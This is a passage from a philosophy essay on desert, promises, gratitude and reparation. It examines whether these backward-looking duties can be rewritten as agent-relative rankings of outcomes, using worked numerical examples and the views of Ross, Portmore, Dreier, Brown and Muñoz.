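| 8 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

Someone who cared only about total happiness would be indifferent between the first three distributions, but the formula ranks them as Ross would. The last row shows why the size of *w* matters. If *w* is greater than 1, the formula ranks Ben having 2 above Ben having 8, even though Ana gains nothing from his loss. Some people accept this, at least for the very wicked, and others think it is cruel. Ross's theory does not settle the matter, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he ranked justice below virtue but left its exact place unclear.

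Desert is easier to treat as a good state of affairs than the other three kinds of backward-looking reason. Your promise to Ana gives you a reason to spend the afternoon with her that Ben doesn't have. A favour you received or damage you did also gives you a reason that other people lack. But if Ana deserves to be happy, it is good that she is happy, whoever brings it about, and everyone has some reason to help. We can also compare how well happiness fits virtue in two universes without asking who is choosing between them.

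Ross had a further reason to treat desert differently. He usually held that only states of mind, or relations between them, are good in themselves. Happiness and virtue are states of mind, so a proportion between them qualifies, but keeping a promise does not. His critics reply that if he accepts this relation as a good, he has little reason to exclude promise-keeping. He also wavered on desert, calling justice a duty rather than a good in his early writings and sometimes even in *The Right and the Good*. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he would lose little by giving up the claim that justice is a good.

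He also thought that some people have more reason than others to correct undeserved inequalities. Many of these inequalities come from social and economic systems that we have taken part in and accepted, which he said strengthens our duty of justice. The extra reason looks more like a duty of reparation, since it depends on our part in causing the inequalities.

The past still matters when we treat desert as a good state of affairs, because people deserve things for what they have done as well as for their character. Some judgements about character may depend only on the present. If virtue is a present state of mind, then a virtuous person's happiness is a fact about how things are now. But suppose that Ana and Ben are equally willing to work, and that both would have dug the village ditch if asked. Ana dug it while Ben was ill. They may be equally virtuous and equally happy now, but only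 Ana deserves the prize for digging it. Whether it is good for her to receive the prize therefore depends on a past act, and we could not tell from a description of the village today that left out its history.

Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) discusses the related claim that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person has it. On a strict view, whether a state is good in itself can depend only on its internal properties, so we test it by imagining a universe that contains nothing else. Ana's pleasure at winning the prize would be the same in such a universe whether or not she had dug the ditch. So someone who holds this view and thinks desert matters must find the value in a larger whole that includes both her pleasure and her digging. On a less strict view, the value can lie in the pleasure itself while still depending on what she did. Either way, the digging affects how good the situation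 is.

Sometimes it also matters how people came to get what they deserve. Suppose a thief deserves to lose $100, but before the police catch him, he accidentally drops $100 down a drain. He now has as much money as he would have had after a fine. If that is enough to give him what he deserves, we need to know only what he did and how much money he has left. But if we think he hasn't yet received what he deserves, the loss has to be a response to the theft, and we must also know why he lost the money.

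## Rewriting backward-looking reasons as preferences over outcomes

The formula for desert ranks distributions of happiness by how closely they match what people have done. Philosophers have tried to construct similar rankings for promises and the other backward-looking reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls a theory *act-consequentialist* if it judges an act by whether some available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To *consequentialize* another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes act-consequentialism give the same verdicts.

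Such a ranking amounts to a set of preferences, so we can ask whether someone who always acted on preferences over outcomes would keep promises, return favours and repair damage in the same cases as Ross's plain man. We can test this with the free afternoon example, starting with the simplest ranking and changing it only when it leads to a verdict most people would reject.

### Counting only welfare

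Suppose we rank outcomes by how much welfare they contain. Helping Ben produces 11 units of welfare and helping Ana produces 10, so you should help Ben. Your promise, Ana's old favour and her wrecked bicycle don't change these totals, so on this ranking you should help Ben in all four pasts.

A longer list of goods would not change this. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and G. E. Moore thought that pleasure is not the only thing good in itself. If we counted the quality of Ana's enjoyment, or the knowledge Ben would gain, we would get numbers other than 10 and 11, but they would also be the same whichever past was real. To make the past matter, we have to change what counts as part of an outcome.

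### Counting the broken promise

In the broad sense, an outcome includes the past. If you promised Ana the afternoon but help Ben instead, the outcome contains a broken promise as well as Ben's 11 units. The British philosopher A. C. Ewing wrote in 1948 that breaking a promise is bad in itself. We can represent this by subtracting 5 from the value of any outcome in which someone breaks a promise.

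If you promised, helping Ana is worth 10 and helping Ben is worth 11 − 5 = 6, so you should help Ana. If you didn't promise, or if Ana has released you, there is nothing to subtract and you should help Ben. The same preferences now favor different actions depending on the past, because the outcomes themselves differ.

This ranking also handles Ross's variant in which either act would benefit A. The penalty is for the breach, not for anyone's loss of welfare, so it counts against giving A a slightly better service than the one you promised.

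The size of the penalty determines how much good would justify breaking the promise. If the penalty is 5, you should break your promise to Ana when Ben would gain more than 15. Ross thought that producing 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000 was not enough to justify a breach, and any penalty above 1 gives that result. Someone who thinks that no benefit could ever justify a breach can rank every outcome with a broken promise below every outcome without one.

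### Whose promise it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that this ranking gets wrong. Abe, Bert and Carl have made equally serious promises to different people. Bert and Carl will break theirs unless Abe breaks his, and nothing else is at stake. The ranking subtracts 5 if Abe breaks his promise and 10 if he keeps it, because then two other people break theirs. So the ranking favors breaking it, but most people think Abe should keep his promise and that Bert and Carl are responsible for keeping theirs. Changing the 5 to another number doesn't help, since two equal penalties always add up to more than one of them.

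The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested that a ranking of outcomes can be *agent-relative*, meaning that it depends on who is doing the ranking. Abe might assign a badness of 15 to his own breach and 5 to each breach by someone else. If he keeps his promise, the two other breaches have a total badness of 10, which is less than 15, so he should keep it. A bystander has no special responsibility for any of the three promises, so she assigns 5 to each breach and prefers that Abe break his.

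An argument by Mark Schroeder shows that, if all three are in the same position, we can't avoid this by saying that Abe's breach is worse than Bert's or Carl's from everyone's point of view. Suppose that each could stop the other two from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Let A be the outcome in which only Abe breaks his promise, BC the outcome in which Bert and Carl break theirs, and so on. If Abe should keep his promise, BC must rank above A. If Bert should keep his, AC must rank above B. It also seems that fewer breaches are better, so A ranks above AC, and B ranks above BC. Then BC ranks above A, A above AC, AC above B, and B above BC, so BC ranks above itself. If Abe and Bert have separate rankings, neither ranking contains the whole chain, and the contradiction disappears.

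With a weight of 15, Abe should keep his promise if breaking it would prevent only two other breaches, but he should break it to prevent four. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, welcomes such results. He thinks you may break a promise to help a friend move house if doing so would save someone from losing a limb, or stop a million other people from breaking similar promises. A ranking handles these exceptions by weighing the broken promise against what breaking it would prevent, whereas an outright ban on breaking promises would have to list them.

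In the original example, raising the weight on your own breaches to 15 means that you should break your promise to Ana and help Ben only if he would gain more than 25. To keep the old threshold of 15, you could instead give your own breaches a weight of 5 and other people's a weight of 2. These weights still fit Abe's case, which requires only that his own breach count for more than twice as much as someone else's.

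### When the promise falls due

Now suppose all the breaches would be your own. Portmore borrows a case in which Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house during the same week, and then realises that he can help either Mark or both Bill and Frank, but not all three. To make the promises the only difference, suppose Mark has as much furniture as the other two together. Suppose also that he is moving first. On Joe's ranking, letting Mark down has a disvalue of 15 and letting the other two down has a disvalue of 30, so he should let Mark down.

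Some people may think that Joe should keep the promise that falls due now, even though he will then break two later. A ranking that weights all his breaches equally can't produce this result. Dougherty (2011) notes in *Agent-neutral deontology* that a rule forbidding someone to kill in order to prevent her own killings at other times must be relative to time as well as to the agent. Similarly, to capture the view about Joe, the ranking has to give extra weight to a breach he commits now. If that breach counts for 40 and each later one for 15, he should help Mark.

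Joe's preferences would then change as time passed. On the day of Mark's move, he would prefer the outcome in which he helps Mark and lets the other two down. A month later, when all the moves are over and each breach counts for 15, he would wish he had let Mark down, even though he had foreseen everything that happened.

Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking should give this verdict. Portmore thinks Joe should let Mark down. But in a second case, where Joe could break his promise to Mark so that another man, David, can keep promises to Bill and Frank, Portmore thinks Joe should help Mark. Weighting Joe's own breaches at 15 and David's at 5 gives both verdicts without any reference to time.

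Frances Kamm's *Guilty Agent Case* seems to point the other way. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over it. If he only needed to minimise his own killings, he should shoot, but most people think he must not. Portmore replies that the man should avoid treating people as mere means, and that he already treated the five this way when he planted the bomb. He can still avoid treating the sixth person this way, so he should not shoot. This explanation doesn't need a time-relative ranking either.

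Portmore's verdict seems right about promises. Joe didn't wrong Bill or Frank by making promises to them, and each of them has the same claim on him as Mark. If David had made the promises, Bill and Frank's complaint would be against David. But the verdict depends on Joe being unable to help all three. If he could help everyone but knows he will be too lazy to help Bill and Frank after helping Mark, his laziness looks like a mere excuse for letting Mark down. Portmore takes this view of a similar case about treating people as means. He thinks you should do your part of the best course open to you, even if you know you won't complete it.

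The table shows what each ranking recommends.

| What the ranking subtracts | You, with no promise | You, after promising Ana | Abe | Joe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for broken promises | Help Ben | Help Ben | Either | Either |
| 5 for any broken promise | Help Ben | Help Ana | Break promise | Let Mark down |
| 15 for your own, 5 for other people's | Help Ben | Help Ana | Keep promise | Let Mark down |
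| 40 for your own now, 15 for your own later, 5 for other people's | Help Ben | Help Ana | Keep promise | Help Mark |

### Favours and damage

The same changes work for gratitude. Suppose we subtract 3 from any outcome in which you never return Ana's kindness. If this afternoon is your last chance to return it, helping Ben is worth 11 − 3 = 8 and helping Ana is worth 10, so you should help Ana. If she will also need help next week, you can help Ben today and still avoid the penalty by helping her then, so helping Ben today is again the better choice. This fits the freedom people usually have to choose when to return a favour. You have no such freedom if you promised Ana this particular afternoon, because you will have broken the promise once the afternoon ends without your helping her.

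Your ranking must also give your own ingratitude more weight than other people's. Otherwise, if neglecting Ana would shame Bert and Carl into thanking the people who had helped them, you should neglect her. Each act of ingratitude would count for 3 against an outcome, so your one act would count for 3 and their two would count for 6. If your own ingratitude counts for 8, you should return Ana's favour.

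Reparation is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions compensating the victim of a past injustice as something a broad outcome can include. We might subtract 4 from outcomes in which you never make up for the damage to Ana's bicycle, so that helping Ben is worth 7 if this is your only chance to repay her. Without agent-relative weights, this approach implies that you ought to spend the $200 you owe her on a lawyer if that would make Bert and Carl pay two similar debts.

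With reparation, we must also decide how to describe the good outcome. We can rank outcomes higher if Ana gets a new bicycle, even if a generous neighbour buys it, while still requiring that the apology come from you.

It is harder to say how much your past wrongs should weigh when other people's lives are at stake. In another of Portmore's cases, you have injected Valentino with two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has injected Vladimir and Vasily with one dose each. You then get two doses of the antidote, enough to save either Valentino or the other two. If your unrepaired wrong counts more than twice as much as each of Yasmin's, you should save Valentino. Portmore thinks a ranking can instead put saving two people above avoiding becoming a murderer. The method allows either answer, and someone who believes strongly in reparation might save Valentino.

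The method also allows rankings that few people would accept. We subtract nothing when you abandon Ana's shed after three afternoons of work, because most people think those afternoons don't matter. But we could subtract 5 for wasted effort, and the ranking would then count sunk costs. So the numbers show which past events matter, but not why they matter.

### Being free to stay at home

Under the rankings so far, you must do whatever has the best outcome. Most people think that if you owe nobody anything, you may spend a free afternoon resting instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains how using two rankings together can allow this. One ranking counts only the welfare of other people. The other counts everyone's welfare but multiplies yours by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

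Suppose that staying at home is worth 4 to you, and that helping Ana or Ben is worth nothing to you. If you have promised nothing, the scores are:

| | Others' welfare only | Your welfare multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 40 |
| Help Ana | 10 | 10 |
| Help Ben | 11 | 11 |

You may stay at home, because nothing beats it on the right-hand ranking, or help Ben, because nothing beats that on the left-hand one. You may not help Ana, because helping Ben beats helping her on both rankings.

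A promise to Ana should make it impermissible for you to stay at home. If we subtract 15 for breaking the promise on both rankings, staying at home still scores 25 on the right-hand one and remains permissible. The penalty there has to be more than 30 to rule it out, because that ranking multiplies the weight of your comfort by ten.

Gratitude seems to need a smaller penalty. If we subtract 3 for never returning Ana's kindness, helping Ben scores 8 on both rankings, and helping Ana scores higher. But staying at home still scores 37 on the right-hand ranking, so you may rest, but if you help anyone it should be Ana. That may be too lenient if Ana is in serious trouble, and too strict if she hardly needs the help. Still, a pair of rankings can distinguish between a reason that takes away your freedom and one that only affects how you use it.

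### A recipe for any theory

We can use a general method instead of finding the right numbers case by case. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes one from the philosopher James Dreier, in which we take whatever features of an act are relevant according to a theory and build them into the act's consequences. Portmore's *Footian Procedure*, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, makes this mechanical. We use the theory to determine which available acts are permissible, then rank the outcomes of all the permissible acts above those of all the forbidden ones. If the theory implies that there is more moral reason to do one act than another, we rank the first act's outcome correspondingly higher.

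For example, Riedener and Schwind think that if Leo promised Karen his model of HMS *Beagle*, he may keep it once she wants it only for kindling. To consequentialize their theory, we rank the outcome in which he keeps the model no lower than the one in which he hands it over. If Karen still loved model ships, we would rank the first outcome lower. We don't need to know how bad a broken promise is, because we base the ranking on the theory's verdicts.

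Dreier, Jennie Louise and Portmore have claimed that this rewriting works for every plausible moral theory, or something close to that. It draws on two main ideas from earlier work by Ewing and Sen, that certain acts are intrinsically bad and that rankings of outcomes can differ from person to person. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Dreier's version, which he calls the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. It says that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdict on every act.

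Extensional equivalence leaves out a good deal. Brown compares it to hiring someone to paint your red house blue, only for him to build a blue replica next door. The replica matches your house in every other respect, but your own house is still red. Similarly, the new theory has the same verdicts as the old one, but the old one need not say anything about which outcomes are good. (Brown then lets consequentializers answer this by defining "the good" as whatever one ought to maximise.)

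### Where the recipe fails

Even if we care only about verdicts, the recipe can fail. Suppose you promised the same afternoon to both Ana and Ben, and breaking a promise is always wrong. Then you will act wrongly whatever you do. Philosophers call this a *prohibition dilemma*. Brown argues that no ranking of outcomes can reproduce it, because whenever you have finitely many options, at least one of them has an outcome that nothing outranks, and act-consequentialism permits that option. If breaking a promise lowers an outcome's value by 15, for example, helping Ana is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and helping Ben is worth 11 − 15 = −4, so act-consequentialism permits you to help Ben.

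Dreier replies that a theory containing such dilemmas isn't plausible, so his thesis doesn't cover it. This reply is reasonable for a theory like Ross's, on which one of the two promises can outweigh the other and you may choose freely if neither does. But philosophers who think dilemmas are real will object that Dreier has excluded a counterexample by definition.

Martin Peterson defends the thesis differently, by allowing circular rankings. If all three options in a choice are wrong, we can rank A's outcome above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, so that each outcome ranks below another. Brown denies that a ranking can be circular. Peterson's solution is also hard to apply to your two promises, since with only two options each outcome would have to rank above the other.

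We also cannot consequentialize a theory that says A is morally better than B, B than C, and C than A, if a ranking of outcomes can't be circular. Ordinary views about promises can look circular in this way. Suppose you promised Ana the afternoon, and she told you that you could help Dora instead, but not Ben. Ana would gain 10 from your help, Dora 10.5 and Ben 11. Between Ana and Ben, you should help Ana, because you promised. Between Dora and Ana, you should help Dora, who would gain more and whom Ana allowed you to choose. If Ana has gone away and you must choose between Ben and Dora, you should help Ben, who would gain more.

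Here the circle disappears when we describe the outcomes fully. Helping Ben breaks a promise when you could have helped Ana, but not when she is away. With a penalty of 5 for breaking the promise, helping Ben is worth 6 when you could have helped Ana and 11 when she is away. The order from lowest to highest is Ben with a breach (6), Ana (10), Dora (10.5) and Ben without a breach (11). So a theory is circular only if it ranks the same three outcomes in a circle even when their descriptions include the relevant history. A circle among the best choices from each pair isn't enough.

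Brown's other example concerns theories that accept less than the best. Suppose an act is right if and only if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best alternative. When you can produce 100, 80 or 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When you can produce 100, 80 or 60, the cut-off is 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. No single ranking gives both results, because the first choice requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

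A consequentializer could reply that settling for 80 when 120 was available is a different outcome from settling for 80 when the most available was 100. Brown's model rules this out by assuming that any set of possible worlds could be someone's options. He does concede that if we considered only the choices each person could really face, two people might never choose between the same worlds, and his objection to agent-relative theories would lose its force.

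That objection starts from the slogan that everyone ought to maximise *the* good. If Abe and Bert have different rankings, there is no single thing they both ought to maximise, so Brown denies that their theory is consequentialist. This dispute is about what "consequentialism" means. It doesn't affect whether preferences can capture promises, since nobody expects Abe and Bert to have the same preferences.

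### Doing it for the right reason

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that the recipe fails for two of the best-known moral theories, Aristotle's and Kant's. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays a barista for his coffee, but not because he owes her the money. Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly, which also requires choosing the act for its own sake and from a settled character. Kant likewise distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting out of duty. By paying, the gangster does a just act and acts in accordance with duty, but he does not act justly or out of duty.

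If the ranked outcomes include only what people do, the gangster's payment ranks as high as the honest customer's, and the ranking misses the verdict that the gangster has not acted justly. We could add motives to the outcomes, since an outcome in the broad sense includes everything that would be true. Hurley accepts that the verdicts would then match. But he says that the best outcome would now be that someone does the right act for the right reason, as Aristotle or Kant defines it. The ranking would repeat his theory and not be a real form of consequentialism.

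Opponents say that Aristotle and Kant are assessing the gangster's character, not his act. Hurley replies by comparing acts to beliefs. If someone believes something true for a bad reason, we deny that he knows it, and that criticizes his belief as well as him. Motives also affect what people go on to do. For example, the gangster will keep the money if he notices that the security camera is broken.

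This problem is more serious for gratitude than for promises. If you spend the afternoon with Ana only because her neighbour is watching, you have still kept your promise. Ross thought that duty concerns what we do and not our motives for doing it, so Hurley's argument does not affect his theory. But if you return Ana's favour only to impress her neighbour, it is doubtful that you have been grateful at all, so a ranking that matches our judgements about gratitude would have to take into account why you helped.

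### One ranking for everyone

Agent-relative rankings can make people seem self-absorbed. If Abe keeps his promise because he gives his own breaches three times as much weight as anyone else's, he seems concerned mainly with keeping his hands clean. Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have therefore tried to forbid Abe's breach using a ranking that is the same for everyone.

Dougherty begins with a bystander who sees someone about to kill one person to prevent two other killings. He suggests that she should hope the killing doesn't happen, and should stop it if she can. Everyone could then share the aim that nobody kills in order to prevent more killings by others. We can express this aim as a claim about outcomes: one killing that prevents two others is worse than the two it prevents. Dougherty doesn't accept this claim, but he doesn't think it is absurd.

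The same idea applies to promises if we subtract 5 for an ordinary breach and 15 for a breach that someone commits to prevent other people's breaches. The outcome then loses 15 if Abe breaks his promise and 10 if he keeps it, so everyone, including the bystander, agrees that he should keep it. This also answers Schroeder's argument, which depends on the premise that one breach is always better than two. On Dougherty's ranking, A can rank below AC because the single breach in A is committed to prevent others.

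Setiya reaches a similar conclusion through his definition of consequentialism. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, he defines it by two claims: you should do one of the acts whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest, and which consequences you should prefer doesn't depend on any reference to yourself. On this definition, a consequentialist need not kill one person to prevent more killings. The post argues that the definition is both too strong and too weak, but the shared preferences are possible whatever we call them.

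Portmore objects that, other things being equal, each of us ought to prefer that someone else break a promise than that we break one ourselves. A shared ranking can't include this preference. He also argues that the proposal goes wrong in Joe's case. Letting Mark down would be a breach that prevents two others, so it would be worse, by 15 to 10, and Joe would have to help Mark. Dougherty can avoid this result by keeping strictly to breaches that prevent *other people's* breaches, since Joe would be preventing his own. The first objection is harder to answer. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's account misses some features of these prohibitions, and Emet thinks that any ranking that captures them must be agent-relative.

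### Present states and whole histories

Both the shared rankings and the agent-relative ones include the past, and any successful ranking must. The two versions of the afternoon differ only in whether you promised Ana. The present is the same in both, including what you and she remember, and so are the futures that would follow from helping her or helping Ben. A ranking of only present and future states therefore favors the same act in both versions, whatever goods it includes and however it weights them. If you should help Ana in one version and Ben in the other, no such ranking is correct.

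Saying that you are now a person who promised puts the promise in the present tense, but it still describes how things came to be as they are. A description of a state leaves that out, so adding it turns the ranking of states into a ranking of histories.

A ranking of histories can tell the two versions apart. If it gives extra weight to what the person choosing has done or failed to do, it can also match most of what people believe about promises, favours and damage. It fails only for theories that allow real dilemmas or cyclic rankings, and for verdicts that depend on a person's motives when the histories leave those motives out.

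## Whether the rewritten preferences explain the duties

Suppose the exceptions can be dealt with, so that some ranking of histories matches ordinary morality in every case. It would still be unclear whether you should help Ana because you promised, or because you should prefer the outcome in which you keep your promise.

Two theories can agree on every verdict and still explain the verdicts differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who think we should always produce as much pleasure as possible. The first thinks that such acts are right because they have the best outcomes. The second thinks that they are right because God wills them, and that God wills them because he is perfectly good. If the second person became convinced that God wanted us to torture children, he would have to conclude that we should, whereas the first would not.

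Philosophers who rewrite duties as preferences disagree about what this achieves. Some think it produces a better theory, others the same theory in different words, and others only a useful model.

### The case for a better theory

Amartya Sen and Portmore think the rewriting improves on both utilitarianism and its rivals. Many people who reject utilitarianism are attracted to the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. But utilitarianism also implies verdicts that most people reject, such as that you should break your promise to Ana for one extra unit of good. Ross's theory has better verdicts but rejects the idea. A ranking that penalises your own broken promises seems to keep both the idea and the better verdicts. If the rewriting loses nothing equally attractive, we should prefer it to both theories.

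As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, supporters of this argument compare their judgements about which acts are right with their judgements about which outcomes a person should prefer, and revise both until they fit. The argument therefore doesn't require a ranking of outcomes that perfectly matches a theory's original verdicts. If a theory implies that you should turn your daughter in to the police, but you think you should prefer the outcome in which you don't, you may have to give up the verdict.

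Portmore argues that we need aims such as keeping promises anyway, to explain why regret can be appropriate. If you break a trivial promise to save a life, you do the right thing, but you should still regret breaking it. The regret makes sense if keeping your promises was one of your aims and you had to sacrifice it. But if you should have this aim, and should pursue your aims when other things are equal, that already explains why breaking promises is usually wrong, so a separate rule against it would be redundant.

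Portmore also considers an indeterminate past. Lupe said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, but she was so drunk that there is no fact about whether she made a genuine promise. If morality simply forbids breaking promises, there may be no fact about whether she is permitted to vote for someone else. He proposes that she should want it to be definitely true that she has broken no promise, and should weigh this aim against the good that a better candidate would do. This is neat, but a follower of Ross could also say that a doubtful promise counts for something.

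The most doubtful step is the claim that we lose nothing equally attractive by changing theories. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* points out that other theories also offer attractive accounts of what makes acts right. For example, you might think you should help Ana because she could reasonably object if you didn't, and find this more convincing than any idea about best outcomes. You might also doubt that breaking your own promise is three times as bad as Bert breaking an equally serious one. You could then accept that the ranking fits the duties and still have no reason to change theories.

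### One theory in two notations

Dreier thinks the rewritten theory is the original theory in different notation. A pot of boiling water is at both 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two measurements don't conflict. Dreier argues that if every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, consequentialism and its rivals also differ only in notation.

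In Dreier's example, two people agree that an outcome's equality helps make it right to bring that outcome about. One calls equality good and the other, following Rawls, doesn't. Dreier thinks they would soon realise they had nothing to disagree about. He takes from Philippa Foot the idea that we have no notion of a good outcome independent of our thoughts about what to choose. If "best" just means "most worthy of choice", everyone agrees that we should choose the best outcome.

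*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* answers him with a theory Nozick once considered, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living things but never sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in amounts that we can trade against each other, but an act either sacrifices someone or it doesn't. So someone who holds this theory has a good reason to call happiness good and treat the prohibition as something else. She can then recognise acts that are wrong despite having better results, such as a lawyer tricking a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause.

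A single score can hide whether an act wrongs someone. If you promised Ana the afternoon and the penalty for breaking the promise is 15, helping Ben instead scores 11 − 15 = −4. An act that breaks no promise but leaves people 4 units worse off also scores −4, though only the first act wrongs Ana. We could record welfare and the penalty separately, but that would keep the distinction that Dreier considers empty.

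People can also agree on how to rank outcomes and still disagree about what to do. In an example by Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, dreadful things will happen if he raises only the left, and things will be fine if he raises neither. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Some philosophers think he shouldn't raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others think he should, because that is part of the best thing he could do. This suggests that "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" are different ideas.

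Dreier's argument is incompatible with the claim that the rewritten theory is better than the original, because if the two are the same theory, neither can be more attractive than the other.

### A model for uncertain cases

Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, and separately Seth Lazar, rewrite moral theories as preferences over outcomes to apply decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Decision theory requires a value for each outcome, which a list of duties doesn't supply. Lazar describes his interest in the rewriting as "purely instrumental".

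For example, suppose you can't remember whether you promised Ana the afternoon. Let *p* be the probability that you did. Helping Ana is worth 10 whether or not you promised. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 15, the expected value of helping Ben is 11 − 15*p*, so you should help Ana if *p* is more than 1/15, or about 7%. If the penalty is 5, you should help her only if *p* is more than 20%.

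To choose between the penalties, we can ask how much Ben would have to gain before you could rightly break a definite promise. As before, an answer of 25 means a penalty of 15, and an answer of 15 means one of 5. Your judgements about cases where you know all the facts can then guide you in cases where you don't.

This assumes that we can weigh a chance of breaking a promise like any other risk. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, a Kantian may reject the assumption. If what matters is the principle you act on, your act either satisfies your obligation or it doesn't, and there is no probability to calculate. The Kantian might say that you should try to remember, ask Ana if you can, and then act in good faith.

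A model can also influence the judgements it was meant to represent. Health economists often compare treatments by how many years of healthy life they add, and the simplest form of this measure counts a year the same whoever gets it. In 1996 Christopher Murray considered adjusting one version for how the years are distributed. He cited evidence that most people care about distribution, but made no adjustment because they disagreed about how it should count. Someone who begins with a ranking of welfare alone might likewise treat promises as an optional addition.

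Colyvan, Cox and Steele don't claim that their models explain our duties, and they accept that the models "either misrepresent or make opaque" a theory's justifications. So objections about explanation are mainly a problem for Sen and Portmore, who offer the ranking of outcomes as the reason acts are right.

### Whether the ranking or the duty comes first

E. F. Carritt argued in 1928, and Ross in 1939, that even if broken promises are bad, we think so only because it is wrong to break promises. If they are right, the badness can't explain the wrongness. We gave Abe's own breach a weight of 15 because that made it come out that he should keep his promise, so the weight can't explain why he should keep it.

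Those who think the ranking comes first reply that we can judge what someone should prefer without judging what anyone should do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, and your child is in the smaller group. You may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group and also that you should prefer that he save your child. So your preference doesn't come from a view about his duty. Similarly, Abe's preference might come from his special responsibility for his own promises.

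The example shows that some preferences don't rest on duties, but promises may be different. It is hard to describe Abe's special responsibility without saying that he has a duty to keep his own promises and no similar duty to make Bert keep his. Suppose you wake up in hospital having forgotten yesterday, and learn that you either kept your promise to Ana or broke it to help Ben. You would probably hope that you had kept it, although the choice is now past. But this could be because you hope you didn't act wrongly. If you then learned that Ana had released you beforehand, you would lose both the hope and the belief that helping Ben would have been wrong. Since you would lose both together, this case can't show which depends on the other.

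### Turning any theory into any other

Hurley and Benjamin Sachs point out that we can use the same method to recast theories in non-consequentialist terms. On one reading of Kant, an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. We can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. The result is a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Few people would conclude that utilitarian duties are based on respect, so a match between a ranking and our duties is not evidence that the duties are based on the ranking.

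Supporters of the rewriting reply that only consequentialism includes the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the outcome you should most prefer. But Sachs notes that their opponents can accept the same ranking of outcomes. Ross could say that Abe should keep his promise because he made it, and that he should therefore prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Ross would then accept the attractive idea too. To exclude Ross's view, a consequentialist has to add that acts are right *because* we should prefer their outcomes. Ross would deny this claim, which Carritt's objection already challenged.

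Mark Schroeder has a different worry about the attractive idea. On this theory, Abe should allow Bert and Carl to break their promises, even though two breaches seem worse than one, because that outcome is "best relative to Abe". This doesn't mean the outcome is good for Abe, who may gain nothing from it. Schroeder argues that "best relative to" is a technical phrase, so we can't have found the idea attractive before we had the theory.

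Michael Smith defines the outcome that is best relative to you as the one you have most reason to desire. Dreier adds that such desires are familiar, since it is natural for each of us to care more about our own children's safety than about other children's. Smith's definition gives "best relative to you" a clear meaning, but it also changes the original idea that it can't be wrong to make things go best. The idea is now that it can't be wrong to do what leads to the outcome you should prefer.

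Portmore defends the new thought by appealing to the nature of action. Whenever we act intentionally, we aim at something, even if only the act itself, as when someone runs just to run. He thinks it is natural to conclude that you should do whatever will make the world go as you ought to want it to.

### Acting in response to the past

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that people who rewrite duties as preferences over outcomes undermine their own reason for being consequentialists. He thinks consequentialism's focus on outcomes is attractive only if acting is simply aiming to produce an outcome. But when we keep promises or punish wrongs, we seem to be responding to something already settled. He calls reasons that concern results *telic*, and reasons that come from the existing situation, such as "I made a promise", *responsive*.

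He compares actions with beliefs. If a despot offered you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you might have a reason to get yourself hypnotised, but the money would not be the right kind of reason for the belief. Belief is supposed to fit the facts, which is why a belief with excellent results can be unjustified. If keeping a promise is also a way of fitting what has already happened, it isn't surprising that breaking one can be wrong even when it has the best results.

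In his main argument, Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish at will. In one case, the villain makes one person vanish to save five others. In another, all six are about to vanish, and he saves five and lets one go. The two acts have exactly the same effects, so if the killing is worse, something other than its effects must make it worse. Saying that one outcome includes a killing doesn't help, because we need a prior difference between the acts to know that only one of them is a killing.

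We can say the same about Ana and Ben, since the outcome of helping Ben includes a broken promise only because of what happened earlier. Muñoz adds that the past is the same whatever you do now, so it can't by itself make one option's outcome worse than another's. He also thinks that anyone who lets past facts distinguish outcomes has in effect accepted responsive reasons, and so can't claim that all reasons must be telic.

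This doesn't show that the ranking gives wrong verdicts, and Muñoz doesn't direct it at Dreier or at people who use rankings only as models. A consequentialist could also answer that you can aim at keeping your promise, just as you can aim at running. But that aim would be to do what you said you would, and it would be odd to deny that such an aim responds to the past. The reply therefore succeeds only if the consequentialist admits the kind of reason that Muñoz wants to defend.

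### Portmore's Kantian answer

Emet and Christopher Howard worry that agent-relative rankings make people self-absorbed. If Abe acts on a preference about whether he himself breaks promises, the explanation seems to leave out the person he made the promise to.

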